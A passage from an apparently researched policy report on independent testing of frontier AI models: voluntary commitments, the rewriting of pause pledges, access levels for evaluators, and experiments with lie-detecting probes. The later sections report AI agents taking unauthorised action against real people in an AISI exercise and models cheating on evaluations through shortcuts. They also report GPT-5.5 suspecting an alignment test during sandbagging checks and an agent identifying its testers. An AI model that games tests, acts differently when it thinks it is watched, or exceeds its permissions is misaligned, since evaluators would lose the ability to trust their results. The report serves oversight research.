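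Anthropic had a reasonable defence on some points. Bullock himself called the draft "pretty reasonable" and thought it better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information. He also saw why someone who did not trust the executive to use emergency powers responsibly might limit them. Anthropic had reason for such distrust, since the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. In a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that preemption should be narrow and come only with a very strong federal standard. He promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators, and said the company was still working on how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

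That defence explains the limits on emergency powers better than it explains self-certification, which protects developers whoever is in the White House. By November 30, Amodei had changed his position on the two points that matter most for testing. His outline for legislation calls for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Critics got a major developer to change its public position in about six weeks, though Congress has not yet seen that position as a bill. The leak made this possible. If the draft had stayed private, lawmakers might have taken it for the most that a safety-minded company would accept.

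### A formality or a floor

Opponents of a mandate fear that companies will meet the law's formal requirements without learning anything. Amodei has written that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might become dangerous but much less clear how to test for the dangers, so early legislation risked creating pointless compliance work. Schruers now raises a similar objection, and wants lawmakers to define what an AI audit would measure, and against which standards, before they require one.

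Some evidence already supports this fear. Calvin's complaints about Anthropic include its "frontier compliance framework", which he describes as a weaker document that supplements the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal use of models. Amodei also defended this framework on grounds of flexibility. If a company can keep one framework for the law and a more ambitious one for itself, an auditor under a law like Illinois's would presumably check the one written for the law. The audit might then confirm only that the company had met its least demanding commitments.

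The FRONTIER Act's drafters tried to guard against this. IVOs would have to explain how their methods will keep pace with the technology, and Commerce would have to revoke the licence of any whose methods had become obsolete. The official would also review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year. Whether these measures worked would depend on a new office having enough expert staff to notice outdated tests.

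Supporters of a mandate reply more simply that even a dull audit is better than none. A legal minimum would still have let Anthropic give METR far more than the law required, but it would have obliged a developer with no evaluators to hire one, open its records and publish at least a redacted report. Companies may well treat the minimum as sufficient, but they can do the same with the accord, which also lets them keep the report private.

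## Whether companies keep commitments that nobody enforces

How much a legal duty would add depends partly on how well companies keep the promises they have already made. This is hard to find out because outsiders see only what companies publish. A developer might bring in excellent outside testers and publish nothing about them, or publish an impressive page about testing that lasted an afternoon. A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it.

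The White House commitments of 2023 provide the best evidence on this question, because they are old enough to have a track record and researchers have checked each one.

### Scoring sixteen companies on the 2023 list

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories: the first seven companies, the eight that followed in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The eight commitments are too vague to mark simply as kept or broken, so the researchers divided them into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the White House text turned into a yes-or-no question. For the promise to encourage outsiders to report faults, they asked whether the company had set up bounties, contests or prizes, and whether it had included AI systems in any bug bounty program it already ran.

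Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each company and supported each answer with a source and a quotation. They used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random would agree about half the time.

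A company's score is the share of the 30 indicators it met. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 indicators (83.3%). It missed those on detecting insider threats, reporting its model's limitations, reporting the uses the model suits, empowering its trust and safety team, and helping citizens understand the technology, an indicator no company met. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. Apple came last with four indicators (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score was 53%.

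Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic amounts to one indicator. The scorers disagreed often enough that the order of the top few companies means little, but their disagreement can't explain the wide gap between the top and the bottom. The average also depends on the weighting. Public reporting has seven indicators and outside reporting of faults has two, so public reporting counts for much more. When the researchers gave all eight commitments equal weight, the average fell to 49%.

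Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. That average counts Palantir, a data analysis company, as a zero, but the paper's detailed table gives it full marks, which would raise the average to 22.9%, still the lowest of the eight commitments. Companies have good reason not to reveal their defences to thieves, so a low score is weaker evidence of neglect here than on any other commitment. Even so, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to meet two of the three indicators.

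### The scores on outside testing

Three of the eight commitments directly concern outside testing. The table shows how many of the 16 companies met each indicator for those three, according to Wang and colleagues.

| Commitment | Indicator | Companies (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal red-teaming | 7 |
| | External red-teaming | 8 |
| | Covers all the risks the White House listed | 2 |
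| Reporting by outsiders | Bounties, contests or prizes | 4 |
| | AI systems in existing bug bounty programs | 7 |
| Information sharing | With other companies | 9 |
| | With governments | 2 |
| | Belongs to a forum for sharing | 16 |
| | The forum shares information on risks | 7 |

Half of the companies could show that outsiders had red-teamed their systems. Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft could not, although they were among the first seven companies to promise such testing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list, which included biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself.

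On reporting by outsiders, the average score was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. These zeros are stronger evidence of inaction than those for weight security, because a company must advertise a bounty to attract reports, so one that mentions no bounty probably has none. Wang and colleagues connect the low scores to the restrictive terms of service that led researchers to ask for a safe harbor. Kevin Klyman, a member of the team, had campaigned for that safe harbor, but the scores do not depend on his view of it, since the two indicators concern only bounties.

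The results on information sharing show how companies can carry out the specific part of a promise without fulfilling its purpose. All 16 belonged to a forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. But only Anthropic and OpenAI could show that they gave the government anything beyond public information, which they did through their testing agreements. Even the nine points for sharing with other companies are generous. Amazon and Anthropic earned theirs by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, which exists partly to share such information, but membership does not show what either company told its rivals.

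### What the scores can show

The study gives a company no points for a commitment if it finds no public evidence that the company kept it. The researchers acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reports, the companies never promised to publish evidence, so some may have kept promises that earned them no points. The 53% average therefore reflects only public evidence, and the share of promises the companies kept could be higher.

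It could also be lower, because a published policy or activity usually counts as success whatever its quality. Anthropic met the indicator on external red-teaming by describing its work with outside biosecurity experts and taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a contest. That was real testing, but a company that gave evaluators two months with an unreleased model would have earned the same single point. Anthropic also received all four points for watermarking by default, because it made no audio or image models. Excluding those four indicators, it met 20 of 26, or 77%.

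The researchers assessed the companies' claims for themselves. Meta claimed to have kept its promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave no credit for sharing information that was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program but did not state that the program covered its AI systems, so it received no point either.

The study also can't show what companies would have done without the commitments. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the group that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps to advertise them. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to compare the signatories with their own conduct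 before July 2023 or with similar companies that never signed.

An earlier check that used a different method found much the same pattern. On the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing, outside reporting of faults and public reports. This agreement makes it less likely that the low scores come only from the researchers' search methods, though both checks relied on what companies chose to disclose.

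### The record by mid-2026

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The July edition covers nine developers and 37 indicators, with evidence up to June 3. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F.

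These grades measure how good a company's safety practices are, not whether it kept its promises, so they can't be compared with the 2025 percentages. They also partly reflect the institute's own priorities, since the indicators include whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey. The experts had no fixed weights, so readers can't tell how much these indicators affected the grades. The institute also concedes that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume they were true. The evidence it collected on outside testing is more useful than the grades.

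Four of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) named outsiders who had tested their flagship models before release. Z.ai told the institute it had commissioned no such tests, and the institute found no outside testers named for the other four. OpenAI gave one of the longest lists, which included Apollo Research, SecureBio, the security firm Irregular, and the American and British government institutes. The leading American developers were therefore doing what the 2023 text asked, at least in form, though the index did not include Microsoft or Amazon.

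The institute also looked for a more demanding kind of review, in which an independent expert checks the developer's own safety tests and whether the company interpreted the results correctly. It found none at any of the nine companies. Companies rely mostly on their own tests when deciding whether to release a model, and an outsider who runs a separate test can miss mistakes in them. Some of this has changed since June. SecureBio has reviewed a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and METR's team has begun work inside the company.

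OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after its staff had been using the model widely. This is consistent with the 2023 promise, which covers public releases. The promise therefore allows hundreds or thousands of employees to use a model before any outsider has finished testing it. Meta reported finishing its outside tests before broad internal use, so finishing that early is feasible.

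The easiest of the 2024 Seoul promises to check is the promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Seven of the original 16 signatories appear in the index. Five of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had published frameworks by June 2026. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not, and neither faced a penalty. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies with no framework gained a little credit in the grading for having signed safety commitments.

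### Promises that companies rewrote

Companies can change their frameworks after publishing them. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. Anthropic's case is the best documented, because its Responsible Scaling Policy had been the most detailed framework and the company publicly explained the change.

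Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of capability and the safety and security measures that each level required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If Anthropic could not put the measures in place, it was to stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their growth outpaced the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that requirement in version 3, released on February 24, 2026.

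Anthropic gave two reasons, "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Presumably, the company reasoned that if one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, dangerous models will still appear, and the careful developer will have less influence over them. Anthropic also said the new version improved transparency and accountability after more than two years of experience with the policy.

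*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which an insider wrote in a personal capacity, added the further defence that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The author conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". This answers the charge of bad faith well, but it is a poor defence of the policy as a safeguard, because legislators, customers and employees who relied on the pledge were relying on that impression.

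thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release models on the strength of arguments that seemed reasonable to the company itself. He did not dismiss the old policy as worthless. In his account it had led to somewhat stronger safeguards at Anthropic, prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks of their own, and shaped the laws in California and New York. But he added that Anthropic had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

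One of the institute's reviewers went further and judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Such an effect is plausible because OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, and Anthropic will now consider a pause only in light of what its competitors do. When companies' limits depend on one another in this way, the least careful company can lead the others to loosen theirs.

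A conditional promise can be more honest than an absolute one the company would not keep. By June 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided that other well-resourced developers, including Chinese ones, stopped on the same verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute objects that neither company specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, and that neither offered to go first. The Seoul promise to stop at a company's own risk limit makes no exception for competitors' conduct, so these conditions are also hard to reconcile with it.

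The new policy opens Anthropic to more scrutiny, and the institute's reviewers credited it with providing for outside reviews of the company's risk reports and third-party checks on whether it follows its procedures. But dropping the pause means that any outside test has less effect. Under the old policy, if an evaluator showed that a model had crossed a threshold without the required protections, Anthropic's own rules would have given it a reason to stop. Under the new one, the company would weigh the finding when deciding what to do.

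Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. That is true of pledges to pause, but less true of outside testing, which the leading developers continued and Anthropic and OpenAI expanded in the autumn. Companies have mostly kept the promises that let them release models on time while abandoning those that might have prevented a release.

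### Writing commitments that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues recommend three changes to future commitments. The first is precise wording that sets a specific goal and states what evidence would show that a company had met it. The 2023 text included red-teaming by independent experts but did not specify how much. A precise version might require at least two outside organisations to test every new model for a stated number of weeks before employees use it widely. Governments often prefer loose wording because it leaves companies room to experiment, but the researchers reply that the details can go in an appendix while the main text stays short. They do not discuss the problem that some companies would refuse to sign.

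They also want each company's duties to fit what it does. All 16 signatories, including some that barely develop models and so had few weights to protect, made essentially the same eight promises. A commitment could name different duties for each company or for each stage of the supply chain. The White House partly did this in 2024, when it obtained promises on sexual abuse imagery and gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks suited to the platforms they run. The September 2026 accord went back to a single list, so Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, made the same promises as Anthropic.

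The last change is for companies to publish evidence that they kept their promises. Six months after signing, each could report what it did about each promise and, ideally, what it would not have done otherwise. Wang and colleagues praise a page on which Anthropic lists its commitments beside the steps it has taken. The page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove that the steps were adequate. The accord requires nothing similar. A single report after six months might come too late, so it would be better to publish evidence with each release. David Robinson, who recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself* (2026) that new models now arrive within weeks of one another. He called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

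These changes would make broken promises easier to spot, but they would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. That pledge was public, written for one company, and more specific than anything on the 2023 list, which did let outsiders notice its removal on the day it happened. Companies could also promise several months' notice before they weaken a commitment, and keep the old terms for any model already in training.

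## How much access, data and time a tester needs

Even a precisely worded promise of outside testing achieves little if testers get only the access a paying customer has. The voluntary commitments let companies choose what access to give. How much they should give depends on what the tester is trying to find out, and two studies from 2026 make that easier to judge.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

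A tester with black-box access sends requests and reads the answers, but may still have far more access than a customer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count as black-box access the ability to switch off the filters around a model, read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and question checkpoints or a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse. A tester with these privileges can find dangerous abilities and jailbreaks before release. But testers can try only a tiny fraction of the requests a model might receive, so the results depend heavily on their skill at drawing out its abilities. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

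Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A tester who sees these probabilities can learn that the model would continue with a harmful word once in a thousand tries without asking a thousand times. Grey-box testers may also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training hid but did not remove, so it gives a better estimate of the most the model could do for a determined user. If testers can see how the filters scored each request, they also learn how close a blocked request came to passing.

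White-box access includes a model's activations, which are the numbers passed between its layers, and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the result. Gradients let a tester search for a failure step by step instead of guessing at wordings. Activations let her train a probe, a small program that learns which internal patterns go with, for example, lying. On models with public weights, such methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that questioning missed. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a restricted-access model by January 2026, though OpenAI's November agreement with Goodfire has probably changed that.

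### What documents, logs and unguarded versions add

A model may give a useless answer to a question about a dangerous pathogen because the developer kept the topic out of its training data, because a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) tells it to avoid the subject, or because a filter blocked the real answer. A black-box tester sees much the same answer in each case, but in the last two, an attacker who gets round the prompt or filter can still obtain the knowledge. Testers can find out whether the model has the knowledge by using a version without safeguards. Information about the training data helps them judge how lasting any gap in knowledge is, although AISI found in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked but that the effect might not survive fine-tuning.

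Charnock and colleagues sort useful information into four kinds: the training data, the settings in which customers use the model, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Developers can share each kind in more or less detail. For instance, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own, but METR had no way to verify this. With full reports and transcripts, an evaluator could see whether a reassuring score meant that the model couldn't do the task or that the test was badly designed.

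Testers also benefit from knowing how a system fits together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand the system's architecture, and that CAISI later found two new security flaws in the released version. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, and only further analysis showed that they could, with a success rate of about 50%.

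Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. They could study what the agents had done, but could not test whether that model would do it again under slightly different conditions.

One kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. Charnock and colleagues note that a backdoor is very hard to find with black-box access, even if the tester has the full training dataset. Extra documents are also of little use if the evaluator has no time to read them.

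### How many requests a test needs

Black-box testing has a statistical limit that is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that a single request brings out a harmful behaviour. The chance that a request misses it is 1 − p, so the chance that n requests all miss it is:

(1 − p)^n

If the behaviour appears on average once in 10,000 requests, a tester who sends 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999^1,000). That chance is still 37% with 10,000 requests and falls to 5% with 30,000. As a rule of thumb, a tester needs about 3/p requests for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, where p is the probability that it appears in any one request.

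A fault that appears once in 10,000 requests still matters in a popular product. With ten million requests a day, users will encounter it about a thousand times, but a tester who sends only 1,000 requests will most likely find nothing. Sending 30,000 would probably reveal it and need not cost more than a few thousand dollars at Fable's prices, but it may trigger the developer's defences against distillation, so the tester may also need the company's permission.

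The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of bringing out the behaviour, independently of the others. Thirty thousand variations on one question provide far less evidence than 30,000 different questions. The formula also assumes that she recognises the behaviour, which is hard if the fault is a subtle lie. Finally, it assumes that her requests resemble those of real users. A backdoor violates this last assumption. If none of her requests contains the trigger, p is zero for her, and she will miss the behaviour however many she sends.

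Deliberate red-teaming works by raising p, the chance that a given query exposes a failure. A skilled tester looks where she expects the model to fail instead of sampling at random, and gradients make that search more efficient. Log-probabilities let her read the chance of a short harmful answer directly instead of counting how often it appears, but they don't help with questions she didn't think to ask.

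### Three levels of access and the EU's "appropriate"

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice promise to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code recognises three standards for what may be appropriate (best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods) but does not specify what each involves. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level (AL) for each.

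| Level and EU standard | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and filters that testers can switch off | System prompt, dangerous topics in the training data, statements about the company's own tests, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, state of the art | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities and filter responses | Adds settings for tools and data access, and detailed methods of the company's tests | At least 20 business days |
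| AL3, more innovative | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines, and the filters themselves | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, and staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for releases with a significant jump in ability, and AL3 where a release decision depends on the result or where technical tools can protect the company's secrets. They based the match with the code on their own reading, and concede that the code is open to interpretation and that following best practice may not be enough to comply with it.

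Even AL1, the lowest level, requires more than evaluators have often received. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, compared with the 20 business days that the code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. A developer could therefore provide a helpful-only model and still fall short of AL1 by allowing too little time.

Charnock and colleagues consider companies clearly able to provide AL2. They cite separate occasions when OpenAI let outsiders fine-tune a model or see log-probabilities, and when OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes details of their safeguards, including filter scores. This shows that each part of AL2 is feasible, but not that any evaluator has had all of them at once. They found no developer that had given outsiders more information about training data than AL1 includes. The training records that OpenAI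 promised Apollo and METR in November 2026 seem to go beyond that, at least for the runs they cover.

### What deeper access costs the developer

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving testers more access. If a tester's findings about weak filters leaked, they would help attackers. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and researchers have shown that activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct some of its parameters. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

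Most of the remedies Charnock and colleagues describe come from other industries. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while an interface passes selected internal signals to the tester. Accounts can expire automatically and open only the files the job requires, and the system can record who looked at what. Charnock and colleagues also recommend on-site reading, escorts and confidentiality agreements, some of which OpenAI used in its July pilot. More ambitious tools would let a tester compute on a model or dataset without seeing it. One of these, the secure enclave, is a sealed piece of hardware that neither side can look into, but it requires all parties to be online together. Such tools need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large models.

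Deeper access also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and following a common standard, so that the two sides don't negotiate every engagement from scratch.

Their conclusion that these measures can probably contain the risks is reasonable, but it rests more on analogy with other industries than on experience with frontier models. Some measures also disadvantage the tester, which they discuss less. If the developer records every file a tester opens, it can see what the tester suspects. A commitment could address this by requiring the records to go to a security team that has no contact with the people under examination.

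### Experiments on access, data and computing power

If a company refuses to give a tester full access to its model, the tester may be able to compensate with more requests or a more powerful analysis. To measure when this works, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how deep a probe's access to the audited model was, how many requests it could make, and how many parameters it had, as a proxy for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

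The fairness task used 1,650 small classifiers. Each made a yes-or-no prediction about a case described by five numbers, one of which showed which of two groups the case belonged to. The probe had to estimate the gap between the two groups' average predictions from 4 to 100 requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, a larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more requests cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is the difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so a tester who collects enough outputs can estimate it without seeing inside.

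In the manipulation task, an auditor asks what the model predicts for one case, and a dishonest developer instead returns the model's response to a similar case that gets the opposite prediction. The probe had to tell these substituted responses from honest ones across 1,500 classifiers. Goyal and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen substituted response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

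A probe that saw only the yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50 however much data and computing power it had. On average, access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More requests helped up to about 100 per classifier, but only when the probe saw more than the prediction. Even with all of this access, the average score was only about 0.69, and the simulated developer always passed on the true internal signals for the substituted case. The experiment did not test a developer that forged those signals as well.

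The lie-detection task came closest to the systems that safety testers care about. Goyal and colleagues used four language models with public weights: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). In the training examples, the models judged whether statements were true, and were sometimes instructed to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model gave the wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

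The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More data could partly replace access to hidden layers. With 3,000 examples and no hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with only 100 examples and one hidden layer. With 3,000 examples and one layer, they reached 0.98. Making the probes 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Using only the text of the replies, the score was 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and only on Mistral could extra data make up for the missing layers. An access rule based on Gemma would therefore give testers too little access to Mistral.

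Goyal and colleagues got more worrying results when they tried the finished probes on other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Where models picked a different answer under pressure from the one they would normally give, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance. For that kind of lie, access to the hidden layers gave worse results than access to log-probabilities alone. More training data also tended to lower the scores on unfamiliar lies, probably because the probes had learned features specific to one kind of lie. Evaluators at frontier developers are looking for deception that nobody has labelled yet, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to the scores they can expect.

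Only the general pattern of the first two tasks' results carries over to large models. The classifiers in those tasks had fewer than a thousand weights each, and the layer nearest the input, which helped to expose manipulation in them, added almost nothing to lie detection. The third task used large models, but only one audit question and benchmark data. The charts of trade-offs between resources also show the best of the 64 runs, while a real auditor won't know which of her attempts is the best. Goyal and colleagues don't claim that their exchange rates are universal. They recommend setting access, data and computing power together for each audit purpose.

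That advice helps in negotiations. A company that refuses to show its model's internals could offer an auditor testing for discrimination a large allowance of free requests instead, and the audit would lose little. The same offer would be a poor substitute in an audit for deception. The findings also show a gap in AL2. Charnock and colleagues class a limited view of activations as grey-box but include activations only in AL3. AL2, the level they consider achievable today, would therefore lack the single hidden layer that helped lie detection most.

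### What a test with the safeguards off can reveal

The latest hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show what testers can do when a developer cooperates. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by AISI on December 1, describes tests of OpenAI models with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled. The models tried to hack Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose defences AISI had strengthened and in which it had not deliberately planted any way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168. In April, a model had completed AISI's much easier network test for the first time, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

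Someone testing the public versions could not have established this. OpenAI had reason to suspect it because its early tests could not rule out that Astra can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal, which is one of its criteria for rating a model "Critical". AISI gave the models a goal and no hints, and its results support OpenAI's rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. The public therefore does not have to rely only on OpenAI's word about the danger.

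The result is narrower than the headline figures suggest. A setup error placed the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without login credentials. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading the result as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". But AISI believes the models can probably do more than it observed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both cautions can be right, because the error made this task easier and the test may still not have reached the models' limits.

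A test without safeguards also doesn't measure how well the safeguards work. To judge the product customers use, a tester has to restore them and try to break them. Together, the two tests show how much a model's safety depends on its filters, and the Astra models evidently depend on theirs a great deal.

Such testing can itself cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times across several models in July 2026, with open internet access and some filters disabled. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and ran the December tests with the internet off. A dozen runs can prove that a model is able to do something, but not that it never will. If every run in the July exercise had carried the same 8% chance of such behaviour, a test of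 12 runs would have had about a 36% chance of missing it. Tests of long tasks are usually small because they are slow and expensive. At $168 each, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million.

### What more access cannot cure

Time is the simplest of the remaining problems, and companies could solve it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess Astra before release and narrowed the scope of its work, but then received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, warns that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. In a short window, they can run the tests they already have, but they can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. The drawback of a longer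 window is that the developer has more time to change the model before release.

Test results also depend on the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it has and how it keeps track of a long task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that changing the harness can decide whether an ability shows up at all. The token limit also affects results. When AISI raised the limit on a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the new limit. Because a score applies only to the harness and token limit used, a report that omits them can make a model look safer than it is.

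Models can also score too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some of them by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Evaluators can catch cheating by reading transcripts, but that takes more time and staff than a four-day assessment allows.

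Results also may not hold outside the conditions of the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure they are informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that this gets harder as evaluators move from a single model to a complete product and then to several agents working together, because each step adds new sources of variation. The lie detectors that failed on unfamiliar lies are a measured example of this weakness, and in that case white-box access did not fix it and sometimes made it worse.

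The hardest problem is that models can recognise a test, as Apollo had already found in its earlier work with OpenAI. OpenAI's playbook describes how Apollo examined GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. Apollo gave it tasks in which it could see that a high score might lead the developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 answered correctly anyway, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the samples without that threat. The correct answers may therefore only show how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

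Making tests more realistic helps only up to a point. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite measures to hide them. NPR quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Mallen is less pessimistic and thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

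For now, the most useful protection is to let evaluators read the model's reasoning, as OpenAI has done for METR and Apollo since GPT-5. Without that access, Apollo would have seen only the correct answers. But evaluators can find the model's suspicions this way only if the model writes them down.

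## Whether testers who need the company's consent can report freely

A developer can give a tester generous access and still control what the public learns from it. In June 2026 OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and gave it a version of the model without guardrails, but kept the right to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report.

### Influence short of dictation

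A developer's influence begins with the choice of tester. METR lists on its website 22 risk assessments that it published between March 2023 and September 2026. Developers cooperated in 19 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. METR therefore assessed every restricted-access system on the list with its developer's agreement.

Developers may also approve individual testers. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team for a six-week pilot due to start in early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Those are proper grounds, but a company could easily cite confidentiality to reject a critic it disliked.

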